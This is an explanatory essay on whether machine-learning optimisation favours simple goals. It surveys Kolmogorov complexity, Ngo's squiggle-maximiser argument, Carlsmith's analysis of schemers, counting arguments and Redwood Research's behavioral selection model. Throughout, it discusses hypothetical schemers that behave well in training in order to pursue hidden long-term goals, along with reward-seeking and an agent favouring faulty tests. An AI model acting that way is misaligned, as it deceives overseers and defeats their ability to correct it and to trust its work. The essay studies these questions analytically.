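# Does optimisation in machine learning favour simple objectives over structure that humans specify?

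## What is claimed, and what "simple" means

Machine learning is a way of making software by search. Engineers choose a score, gather data, and run a process that repeatedly changes the program to improve its score, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. They therefore specify only part of the result, and the search determines the rest. Researchers disagree about whether the search tends to favour simple structure and simple goals, and whether it preserves the things people care about when the score does not require them.

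Most of today's leading systems use a family of methods called deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a deep network as layers of small connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and a modern language model has billions of weights. When the network makes mistakes on its training examples, an algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjusts the weights. Gradient descent works out whether a small increase in each weight would improve or worsen a score that people have written down, called the training objective. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the better direction and repeats the process many times.

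Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the developers' procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check on a mathematical answer or a piece of code.

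### What the data and the score leave open

When a network has billions of weights, many settings of those weights usually fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. Similarly, if a row of dots lies exactly on a straight line, infinitely many curves also pass through every dot. The line and the curves differ between the dots, and the dots alone don't determine which is right.

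An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process choose one solution over another when the data allow both. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats it as a basic lesson of the field that every learning algorithm has such a bias, in the form of restrictive assumptions that bring success in some circumstances and failure in others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference among solutions that a model can all represent. For example, a model may be able to represent a wild curve even though training tends to end at a straight line. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards solutions that are simple by some stated measure. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes modern networks as having such a tendency even before training, which is an empirical claim.

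A system's training score also leaves open which goal it has learned. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI systems might perform well in training only to gain power later, and calls such a system a schemer. Suppose that developers reward an agent for the gold coins it collects in each run of a task. An agent that values gold coins will score well. Carlsmith points out that other agents will too, including one that values something that always went together with coins in training, one that values the reward itself, and a schemer that values none of these and collects coins for strategic reasons. The training objective is the same in every case, but the learned objective, meaning the goal that the trained system actually pursues, is different.

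Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that training could favour simple goals. A simpler goal might take up fewer weights and free the others for useful work, so that the system scores higher and ordinary optimisation pressure favours the goal. Alternatively, gradient descent might favour solutions for their simplicity as well as their score, much as scientists sometimes accept a slightly worse fit for the sake of a simpler theory. Apart from noise, a simple goal that lowers performance could win only in the second case. Evidence that untrained networks already lean towards simple functions supports only the second possibility, but Carlsmith finds the first more compelling.

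### Three claims

"Optimisation favours simplicity" can mean at least three things:

(a) Trained networks compute simple functions. Among the input-output rules that fit the data, training tends to find one of the simpler ones.

(b) Trained systems acquire simple objectives. The extreme example is the squiggle maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose objective is to produce as much as possible of some small pattern that has no value to people.

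(c) As methods improve, engineers remove the structure they once specified by hand, such as rules, features and constraints, and rely on the search instead.

Claim (a) does not entail claim (b). A network that fits a straight line to a set of points computes a very simple function but has no objective. In chess, the objective "win the game" is short, but the function that picks winning moves is extremely complicated. When a system does have a goal, that goal is one component of what the network computes, so a bias towards simplicity in the whole does not determine which components will be simple.

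There is also reason to doubt that the cause of (a) would carry over to goals. One explanation of simplicity bias is that patterns in the world tend to be simple, so learners that expect simplicity predict well. Carlsmith observes that this explanation applies less readily to goals, because (setting some forms of moral realism aside) there are no true goals for a system to get right. A bias towards simple goals would have to be like the preference of a person who thinks no morality is correct but still favours a simple one, out of a habit acquired in subjects where simple theories tend to be true. Gradient descent could produce such a bias, but showing that it does would take separate evidence.

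Claim (c) may concern only the means by which a system meets its objective. Engineers can write detectors for edges and shapes by hand and assemble them into a program that recognises faces. In a deep network, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, the first layers learn to detect edges and deeper layers combine these into faces, without anyone coding the features. Engineers still decide that the system should recognise faces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a stronger example, because people's preferences supply the reward. A design can therefore drop every hand-written rule about language while taking in more human judgement through its training objective. Even a complete history of discarded features would not show that the objectives had become simpler too.

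### Kolmogorov complexity

Claims (a) and (b) are empty until someone says how to measure simplicity. The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces a given object. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. For the record of a million coin tosses there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, recount how Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin reached the idea independently in the 1960s. They write it as

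K_A(x) = min{ |p| : A(p) = x },

where A is the programming language, p a program in that language, |p| its length in bits, and x the output.

The value of K_A(x) depends on the language A, but the invariance theorem limits how much. There is a universal language U such that, for every language A, some constant c satisfies K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c for all x. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove this by numbering all the languages. A program in U begins with e zeros and a one, where e is the number of language A, and the rest is a program in A, which U runs as A would. The prefix adds e + 1 bits whatever the object is. In everyday terms, the constant is the length of an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in the other. Two universal languages can interpret each other, so their values of K for any object differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object.

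Whether a constant is negligible depends on the size of the object measured. Kolmogorov, quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, supposed that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, which would make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* practically unique. But *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large and then has a very great effect on short strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) adds that for any sequence, there is a machine on which that sequence has minimal complexity. Sterkenburg traces the difference to whether the machines or the sequence are chosen first. For two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as the sequence grows, but if the machines are chosen after the sequence, the gap "can be literally anything".

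Goals seem to have short descriptions, so the choice of language can affect which of two goals counts as simpler. Suppose, for illustration, that switching between two languages changes the length of any object's shortest description by at most 300 bits. The switch could lengthen one goal's description by 300 bits and shorten another's by as much, so their ranking is safe only if the lengths differ by more than 600 bits. Many objectives compared in this debate would take far fewer than 600 bits to describe, so their lengths could not differ by that much. A claim that one such goal is simpler than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the language.

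For a neural network, it is not obvious what the language would be. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the code if a network's algorithm were rewritten in, say, Python from the number of parameters (roughly, weights) the network uses to encode the algorithm. He leans towards the second measure because training has a limited number of parameters to work with, though he leaves open exactly how to count them. He also does not assume that all such measures track a single objective simplicity. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experimenters use stand-ins such as how far a compression algorithm can shrink the object.

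### Simple given what?

A description can also be short because the reader already knows a great deal. Conditional complexity captures this. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff define it, following Kolmogorov, as

K_B(x | y) = min{ |p| : B(p, y) = x },

the length of the shortest program that produces x when it receives y as an extra input. The invariance theorem holds for this quantity as well, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out, and the warning about short descriptions comes with it.

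Spelling out the instruction "be kind" from physics alone would take an enormously long description, because people, wishes, harm and much else would have to be defined in terms of particles. A system that already models human text may need little more than the two words, since the model contains nearly all of the content. Kindness is therefore complex in absolute terms but simple conditional on a body of human writing. Arguments that human values are too complicated for a training process to find often rely on absolute complexity, but a goal that forms in a pre-trained language model can draw on a system that already has most of the concepts.

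Carlsmith makes the same point using the examples of pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese aesthetic of imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* may well take more parameters to represent, but once a network has both concepts, it is unclear why aiming at *wabi-sabi* should take many more parameters than aiming at pleasure. However, if the network stored its concepts in something like a numbered list with the simplest first, a complicated concept would have a longer address, and pointing to it would take slightly more parameters. This reply depends on a particular picture of how networks store and retrieve concepts, and Carlsmith doubts that we should rely much on it.

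The size of the effect can be estimated for tasks, but not yet for goals. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and then allow the program to use the weights of a pre-trained model. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, their three pre-trained models began with accuracies between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The knowledge was clearly in the weights, because the best result for the smaller Olmo3-7B by any of the team's methods was 67.6% from the pre-trained weights and 1.1% from random ones.

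These figures are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. They also exclude the code of standard Python libraries. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not estimate how long a program would have to be without a pre-trained model, so the size of the saving is unknown. Performing a task is also different from having it as an objective. Still, the experiment shows that adding a few hundred bytes to a pre-trained model can produce behaviour that would presumably take a very long program to specify from nothing. If goals work at all like tasks in this respect, a preference for short additions to a pre-trained model would only weakly disfavour complicated human concepts.

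### Simple hypotheses and simple algorithms

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things equal, the simpler of two hypotheses is more likely to be true. Carlsmith warns against applying it directly to forecasts about the outcome of training, such as "training will produce a schemer". The simplicity of the algorithm that the trained network runs could influence gradient descent, but the simplicity of the forecast is irrelevant.

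Carlsmith's illustration is a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally suspect. "The murderer is a man" is in one sense simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it covers more suspects and needs less evidence to establish. He calls this trivial simplicity, since "simple" here just means "probable beforehand". It has no bearing on whether any particular man is simple. Similarly, "training will produce some goal that nobody intended" may deserve a high probability because it covers a vast number of possible systems, even if every one of those systems runs a longer algorithm than the intended one would. Counting possible goals is a separate argument from measuring the length of the algorithms, and calling both "simplicity" risks counting the same consideration twice.

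The theory of ideal prediction does not show that good learners must prefer simplicity either. Solomonoff induction, often cited as support for this claim, is a theoretical method that averages the forecasts of an infinite class of predictors and, in its usual form, gives more weight to those with shorter programs. On any sequence of data, the total loss of such an average (measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log w(i), where w(i) is predictor i's initial weight. As Sterkenburg stresses, this guarantee holds because every predictor has some positive weight, and it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. Extra weight on short programs does tighten the bound when a short program predicts well, but expecting one to do so is an assumption about the world, and which programs count as short depends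 on the chosen language. The theory cannot establish whether gradient descent makes a similar assumption, or whether that assumption extends to goals.

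## Arguments from first principles about the goals training selects

Several writers have tried to work out what advanced AI systems would want by reasoning about intelligence and training in general. Most of this reasoning appears in essays and comments on internet forums, and the writers often concede that their premises are informal. It can't settle what gradient descent does, but it can identify what would have to be true for training to favour simple objectives over structure that humans specify.

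### From compression to squiggles

In 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out an explicit argument that the goals of AI systems would become simpler as the systems became more intelligent. He was reconstructing the thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. Ngo neither endorsed the argument nor assumed that Yudkowsky would. It has three premises:

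(1) Greater intelligence puts pressure on a system to compress its representations, including its representations of its goals.

(2) The simplest goals are decomposable and broad in scope, and so resemble squiggle maximisation.

(3) Nothing stops the compression before goals reach that point.

The case for compression starts from Ngo's definition of intelligence as, roughly, the ability to find patterns in the world and use them. A system that recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can store the fact that there is a cat, plus whatever details the pattern leaves out, and discard the rest. File compression software works in much the same way. Ngo supposes that a machine could compress its knowledge in pre-training, in fine-tuning, or through techniques that nobody has invented yet, just as scientists reach compact theories through debate, solitary thought and even dreams.

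A goal is linearly decomposable if its score is the sum of separate scores for many small parts. "As many squiggles as possible" is decomposable, because the total is the sum of the counts in each place. "A well-planned city" can't be scored this way, because the value of a park depends on what surrounds it. Ngo suggests that decomposable goals are simpler because they don't need to specify how the parts interact.

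A goal is broad in scope if it has no tight limits on where it applies. Restricting the squiggles to "this room" might not simplify the goal, because a room is a human concept with unclear edges, such as whether the doorway is part of it. A superintelligent system might find it easier to define the boundary in terms of physics, such as everything that a signal from here could ever reach. Ngo calls this part of the argument vague and speculative. His earlier version used goals with no bounds, and he changed it after Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate constraints on rational choice.

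Training ought to resist any drift towards squiggles, since a system that made squiggles instead of doing its task would earn little reward. Ngo answers that a deceptively aligned system, or schemer, behaves well now to earn people's trust, whatever its long-term goal is. Different long-term goals then earn the same reward, so regularisation, meaning any part of training that penalises complexity, can simplify the goal without lowering the score. The system's goals become steadily stranger without any change in its behaviour.

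Ngo finds a human precedent in utilitarianism, the family of moral theories that tell people to maximise total welfare. Some utilitarians define welfare by a list of good things, which takes a long description. Others define it as the satisfaction of preferences, which is shorter but gives weight to preferences that seem meaningless. Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure, and the most extreme of them would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces pleasure most efficiently, a goal close to squiggle maximisation. The example shows that a reflective mind can give up most of its values for a simpler theory. But the people who keep the long list have reflected too, so the example doesn't show that reflection usually favours simpler goals.

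### Whether goals compress as beliefs do

In a follow-up, Ngo raised objections to his own premises. One is that highly compressed knowledge is slow to use. In theory all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model of particle physics, but most large-scale consequences are very hard to derive from it. People and language models therefore store vast numbers of facts that they could in principle derive. Ngo gives the example of a park ranger who knows a great deal about the local animals and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger could now forget some facts and rederive them, but it is more useful to keep them and use the theory to organise them.

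Ngo therefore replaces compression with what he calls systematicity. He claims that more intelligent systems arrange their representations in a hierarchy, with a few simple ones from which the rest could be rederived, even if the total amount stored does not shrink. He admits that he can't justify this rigorously. The new premise also supports the conclusion less strongly, because an agent could organise many particular values under a few principles without discarding them, just as the ranger keeps the facts about the animals.

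Another objection is that goals may be compressed much less than beliefs. A compact theory helps beliefs match the world, but goals don't have to match it. Ngo replies that the boundary between the two is blurred, since wanting something is roughly equivalent to believing that it would be good. He also argues that an agent which pursues its goals hard will keep meeting cases that its categories don't cover. If it decides each case arbitrarily, its concepts will grow increasingly complicated, whereas a unifying principle would keep them manageable. Moral philosophers face the same choice when a theory implies something strange in a thought experiment. They can add an exception or accept the strange conclusion. Since philosophers do both, the argument is a reason to expect some pressure towards simpler goals, but it doesn't establish how strong that pressure is.

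The agent might also resist changes to its goals. Ngo argues that, by default, an AI system won't want its goals to change much, because the change would harm its current goals, and that it might sacrifice some intelligence to protect them. He thinks this objection holds however intelligent the system becomes. But it assumes the system has some control over the process that changes it. During training, regularisation acts on the weights whether or not the system would approve, so the objection applies better to systems that direct their own development than to systems that developers are still training.

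Commenters raised the more basic objection that representing a goal more briefly does not make the goal itself simpler. One of them imagined a crude AI whose goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the whole numbers between 1 and 10. When the AI becomes more intelligent and acquires the concept of an even number, it can represent its goal as "choose an even number". This description is shorter, but the AI will accept exactly the same numbers. In the commenter's terms, the agent has moved from one ontology (the set of concepts it uses to describe the world) to a better one. If f is the translation from the old ontology to the new, then f(G) may be much shorter than G, but translating it back gives approximately G again. The compression premise can therefore be true even if the content of an AI's goals never changes.

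Ngo replied that a translation often can't be both faithful and short. Suppose someone who believes the earth is flat wants to reach its edge, and then learns that the earth is round. To represent the original goal exactly, they would have to keep an imaginary physics in which the photographs from space are fakes. They would more naturally adopt a similar goal that is simple in the new ontology, such as going into space, reaching the poles or exploring places no one has been. The same can happen with concepts that are merely untidy. Air is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen with a little argon, so someone with a goal about air must decide whether slightly different mixtures count. They may end up with a goal about gases in general, until "gas" starts to look untidy as well.

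Both examples are sound, but the better ontology has an exact match for "even number" and none for "the edge of the earth". Ngo's argument therefore depends on how badly a better understanding of the world disrupts the concepts that define a system's goals. It also requires these changes to accumulate, because going into space is still recognisably related to reaching the edge of the earth. Arriving at a goal with no human meaning would take a long series of such replacements, each losing something that people care about.

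Another commenter questioned whether intelligence makes goals simpler overall. A human may represent things more compactly than a dog does, but humans also represent many things that dogs can't. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. If more intelligent systems acquire new goals while compressing old ones, the total complexity of their goals could grow. A richer ontology would make some very simple new goals available, but a participant pointed out that it would also add new goals at every other level of complexity.

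### Yudkowsky's own position

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Ngo's first post that his case does not depend on the squiggles being small or simple. A misaligned superintelligence might instead build giant mechanical clocks, or nickel squiggles as large as a solar system. He is concerned that the result would have no value, even to someone with a very broad view of what can be valuable.

He does think small squiggles are more likely than chance, but for a reason unrelated to compression. If each object of some kind scores one point, an agent with limited resources scores the most by making each object as small as it can be while still counting. The objects would then be small because the agent pursues its goal efficiently, even if training did not make the goal itself simpler.

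When Ngo asked for a number, Yudkowsky put the odds that an uncontrolled superintelligence would primarily value tiny squiggles at perhaps 1 to 3 (one chance in four). He added that he had never considered the question before that day and that the odds might be off by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. Ngo also asked whether such a system's goals could be as complicated as a typical person's preferences about how civilisation should be organised. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't shock him if they were far more complicated than human goals. He suggested that gradient descent might create internal preferences much faster than evolution and human learning did, and that many of these might survive the system's reflection on them, although he thought they were much less likely to survive than to be created. Alternatively, random detail might enter an early version of the system's reflection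 and then become fixed.

Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore does not depend on claim (b), that trained systems acquire simple objectives. Good evidence that learned objectives are complicated would not undermine his position, as long as the complications had nothing to do with what people want. Evidence of a general bias towards simplicity would not by itself support him either, since the goals people intend might also be simple for a system that already understands them.

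### What simplicity would gain a schemer

In Ngo's argument, a system's goals can become simpler without reducing reward only once the system behaves well for strategic reasons. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* examines whether a preference for simplicity could produce such a system. A system that scores well without scheming needs a goal whose direct pursuit earns high reward, and relatively few goals meet that condition. A schemer can have almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal, because it earns reward as a means to that goal. The simplest goal in this much larger set is likely to be simpler than the simplest non-scheming goal, so training that favours simple goals could favour schemers.

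Carlsmith takes this argument mainly from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Hubinger's toy analysis treats the complexity of a trained system as a sum:

complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimisation procedure + complexity of the goal.

The analysis assumes that the first two terms are the same for every candidate, so only the goal can make one simpler than another. Carlsmith doubts this assumption. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop behaving well, and that reasoning may require extra parameters, which could cancel out any saved by having a simpler goal.

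The size of the saving also depends on the goal developers intend. If it is "act in accordance with human values", almost any alternative looks simpler. But a system can fail to scheme without having learned human values. Its goal might be to get gold coins, or reward for its own sake, and Hubinger and his co-authors have suggested that minimising the error in predicting the next word is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. In such cases a schemer's goal can't be much simpler.

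Carlsmith estimates that the saving from a simpler goal is small, even when the alternative is complicated. Suppose a language model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 of them, or about a millionth of the model's capacity. The actual saving would be smaller, because a schemer also needs these concepts to perform well in training, so it would avoid only the extra parameters needed to use one as a goal.

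Carlsmith also gives a rough upper limit on how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. He supposes that the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, and that a goal consists of a pointer to one of them. Strings of 50 bits are enough to give each concept its own label. If one parameter stores one bit and the best non-scheming goal has a label of average length, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity. He offers this estimate as an aid to intuition and expects a careful version to be tricky.

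Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how simplicity affects training. If a simpler goal helps only by leaving more capacity for useful work, the gain is negligible. But Hubinger, as Carlsmith understands him, imagines that the probability of training picking a model depends directly on the model's simplicity. If every extra bit halved that probability, saving 50 bits would multiply a schemer's odds by 2^50. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way. The same rule would also penalise the bits needed for the schemer's extra reasoning, and 100 of those would more than cancel the saving. The argument works only if training strongly and directly favours simplicity and the scheming algorithm is shorter as a whole.

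A strong preference for simple goals would also have odd consequences. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal available to a system with a detailed model of physics. If training selected strongly for simplicity and the path it took did not affect the result, even training on a task about collecting gold coins should produce a system that maximises hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. One could reply that whatever is prominent in training becomes simpler to adopt as a goal, but this would help the intended goal and the reward at least as much as it would help a schemer's goal.

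Scheming usually makes sense as a way for a system to protect its goal until it can act on it. If training keeps simplifying every goal, good behaviour won't preserve the goal, and a system that understood this would have less reason to scheme. This is also a problem for Ngo's scenario, in which a deceptive system's goals drift while its behaviour stays constant.

Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things equal, but that the difference may be very small. He gives more weight to the extra reasoning that schemers must do, starting with the decision to play along with training. This reasoning takes time and computation that a system with the intended goal could spend on the task, and he presents it as the main argument against schemers among those that compare finished systems.

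### Counting the possible goals

The counting argument reaches a similar conclusion without any premise about simplicity. Many different goals would lead a system to scheme, but a system that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Most possible systems that score well are therefore schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one.

Carlsmith discusses this strict version but prefers what he calls a hazy one. On the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid them all. This argument does not require training to pick among possible systems at random.

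Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples. One that merely memorises its training examples can do anything on new ones, so far more networks memorise than generalise. By the same reasoning, training should almost always produce networks that memorise, but the practical success of deep learning shows that it doesn't.

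Belrose and Pope use the example of a network that earlier researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible input-output rules is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The training set contained only 992 problems. Nearly all the rules that fit those problems give wrong answers elsewhere, but the trained network did well on problems it had not seen. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more of the bad rules, but Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better.

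Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which shows that real networks can represent the bad rules, even though gradient descent avoids them. The team added a term to the training objective that rewarded a network for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training data but got less than 53% of the test data right, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the test data, and many of the bad solutions lay close to the good one in the space of possible weights.

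Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any. The principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with a random chord of a circle. If we draw the chord between two random points on the circumference, it is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle a third of the time. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, it is longer half the time. Neither answer is correct unless we know how the chord is drawn. Belrose and Pope still accept that ignorance about AI systems' goals is a reason for uncertainty about them.

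Carlsmith based his reply on this last point. If we know only that Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to think he quite likely ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. A count would have misled us about his leisure, but we learn little from that about his taste in food. Similarly, knowing that gradient descent avoids memorisation isn't enough to conclude that it avoids schemers. For that, we would need to know which property it favours and whether schemers lack it.

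Even if training prefers systems that behave consistently on old and new data, that would not clearly count against schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout and changes its behaviour only when its opportunities change. If training prefers simplicity, the question is again whether schemers are simpler. Carlsmith also asked what Belrose and Pope would use in place of indifference, since most of us would spread our suspicion widely if we knew only that one of a thousand townspeople was a murderer. Belrose answered that a detective can count people, and should use any available evidence about them anyway, whereas goals have no natural unit to count because one can divide them as finely as one likes.

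Another reply is that counting is legitimate, but the parody fails because it counts functions instead of settings of the weights. Training adjusts weights, and many different settings compute the same function. If training resembled a random draw from all the settings that fit the data, the probability of a function would be proportional to the volume of weight space that computes it. There is evidence that simpler functions occupy more volume, so a generalising rule could then be much more likely than any particular memorising rule, and even than all of them together.

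But this reply also removes the original argument's main premise. The argument now depends on how much of weight space belongs to networks that pursue goals that would motivate scheming, not on how many such goals there are, and neither side has an estimate of that. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly says of a later version of the argument that anyone who counts schemers should base the count on the prior of actual neural networks. Participants also disagree about whether a network runs one definite algorithm that could be counted.

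Belrose and Pope believe that what is known about this prior counts against scheming. Networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could now succeed. This is suggestive, but a useful language model must already respond sharply to some small changes, such as adding the word "not" to an instruction. One reader also pointed out that their comparison with memorisation is limited, because engineers had already put effort into techniques that prevent memorisation and no one had yet done the same for scheming.

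The counting argument also assumes, without stating it, that a system contains a definite goal to be counted. Belrose and Pope regard talk of goals as a convenient summary of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. The system has a simple objective and can search as widely as one likes. They think more search would yield plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate, rather than a scheme to prevent lawsuits by taking over the hospital. Carlsmith responds that people do act on explicit goals, as when someone buys a flight to New York because they want to be there. A system that planned in this way would literally have a goal.

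### Human values as a small target

Another argument contrasts the simplicity of intelligence with the complexity of human values. The procedure that produces an intelligent system seems to be short, since general learning methods have repeatedly outperformed systems built on hand-coded knowledge. Human values, on this view, are a particular and complicated product of the environment in which our ancestors evolved, so there is no reason to expect a search for intelligence to arrive at them. One defender compared them to his own liking for vanilla ice cream, which he has no reason to expect advanced alien species to share.

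In the discussion of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reader summarises the dispute in terms of the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky stresses that the space is vast and that humans occupy a tiny corner of it. Quintin Pope expects AI systems to occupy only a small corner too, near ours, because they learn by similar processes and mostly from text that people wrote. If so, the size of the whole space doesn't show where training will end up. Pope and Belrose criticise the counting argument for assuming that it does. The argument that training would miss a small target relies on the same assumption, unless there is another reason to expect a miss.

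The opposing view is that an AI system with a good model of the world will understand human concepts anyway, so developers only have to point its goals at them. Carlsmith's estimates support the idea that the goal doesn't need to contain a long description of human values, if 50 bits can single out any of a million billion concepts. But 50 bits can single out any of the other concepts too, so the estimates don't make human values a likely choice. In practice, the training objective and the data determine which concept the goal points to. If these reward answers that please human raters, they may select the concept "what pleases raters", which takes no more bits to single out.

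This may be why Yudkowsky expects trouble even with simple goals. According to the same summary, he thinks it would be hard to make a powerful AI system pursue a task such as duplicating a strawberry, which requires no account of human values. Pope thinks it isn't that hard in principle. If Yudkowsky is right, the main obstacle is controlling any learned objective at all, rather than the complexity of human values.

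*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises how Yudkowsky and Nate Soares support their thesis that AI systems trained by methods like today's would have preferences very different from ours. It objects that they rely on an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. The analogy does show that an optimisation process can produce minds whose goals differ from what the process selected for. But how far the goals differ, and whether they are simpler, would depend on details that differ between gradient descent and evolution.

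### Which motives training reinforces

A more recent approach is to consider first what a motive does during training, and only later how simple it is intrinsically. *The behavioral selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in December 2025, starts from the principle that we should expect AI systems to have cognitive patterns that produce behaviour that causes those same patterns to be selected. A cognitive pattern is anything inside the system that influences its actions, from a small habit, such as reaching for litter on seeing it, to a long-term goal.

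*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines how strongly training selects for a pattern by working out which actions the pattern would lead to, then using a diagram of causes and effects to trace how much those actions increase the pattern's influence on the deployed system. The main example is a coding agent that earns reward for the number of tests its program passes, plus a score from another model that judges its work. If some of the tests are faulty, a motive to write the program the user wants will sometimes lose reward that a motive to pass the tests would earn. Training then strengthens the motive to pass the tests, whichever motive has the shorter description.

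Three families of motives do about equally well by this standard. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* defines fitness-seekers as patterns that pursue influence in deployment for its own sake, or pursue something that leads closely to it, such as reward. Schemers pursue the same influence as a means to some other long-term end. The third family consists of patchworks of narrower drives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour, though none of them aims at reward in general. A squiggle maximiser could be a schemer, but its reward would come from its strategy, which would work equally well for a system with a complicated goal.

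Behaviour alone therefore can't decide between the families. Mallen says the choice depends on what he calls implicit priors, which include the network's inductive biases. Simplicity might favour fitness-seekers and schemers over a patchwork, because each has a single goal that applies in every situation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and involves no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A schemer must also work out that reward serves its other goal.

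It is not always clear whether such a consideration is a prior or a selection pressure. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that slow reasoning should count against a pattern only if it lowers the reward, in which case the slowness already affects selection. The same question applies to simplicity, and experiments could help answer it. If simple goals have an advantage because they free capacity, that advantage could vanish when the task or network size changes, while a direct preference for simple goals should persist when performance is held constant.

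The model's predictions depend on how accurately its diagram represents the training process, and Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their example omits important mechanisms. The model also assumes that the relevant patterns arise early enough for training to reinforce them. Training cannot reinforce a motive that the network never acts on, even if that motive would have earned the highest reward.

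## Mathematical results on simplicity and omitted preferences

The dispute about counting arguments left open how much of a network's weight space belongs to each kind of solution. That question now has a fairly good answer for simple and complex functions, at least in small networks. Other results concern how a bias towards simplicity trades off against accuracy, whether such a bias could recover people's preferences from their behaviour, and what happens to things people value when the score omits them. Real training doesn't exactly satisfy the assumptions of any of these results.

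### Random weights and simple functions

Suppose we choose all of a network's weights at random and never train it. The network still computes some function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function that those weights compute. Many settings compute the same function, so random weights can produce some functions far more often than others. They argue that the probabilities obey an upper bound:

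P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound follows from a coding argument. Anyone who knows the map can work out the probability of every function and assign short codes to the likely ones. For example, a function with probability 1/1,024 can have a code of about 10 bits. The code and a description of the map together identify the function, so a function with high probability can't be very complex unless the map is too. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore require the map to have a short description compared with the functions, and they argue that neural networks meet this condition.

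The bound sets only an upper limit on each function's probability, so it does not guarantee that a given simple function is common. It also does not prove that any particular network is biased, since a map that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it too. Researchers have to measure the size of the bias in experiments.

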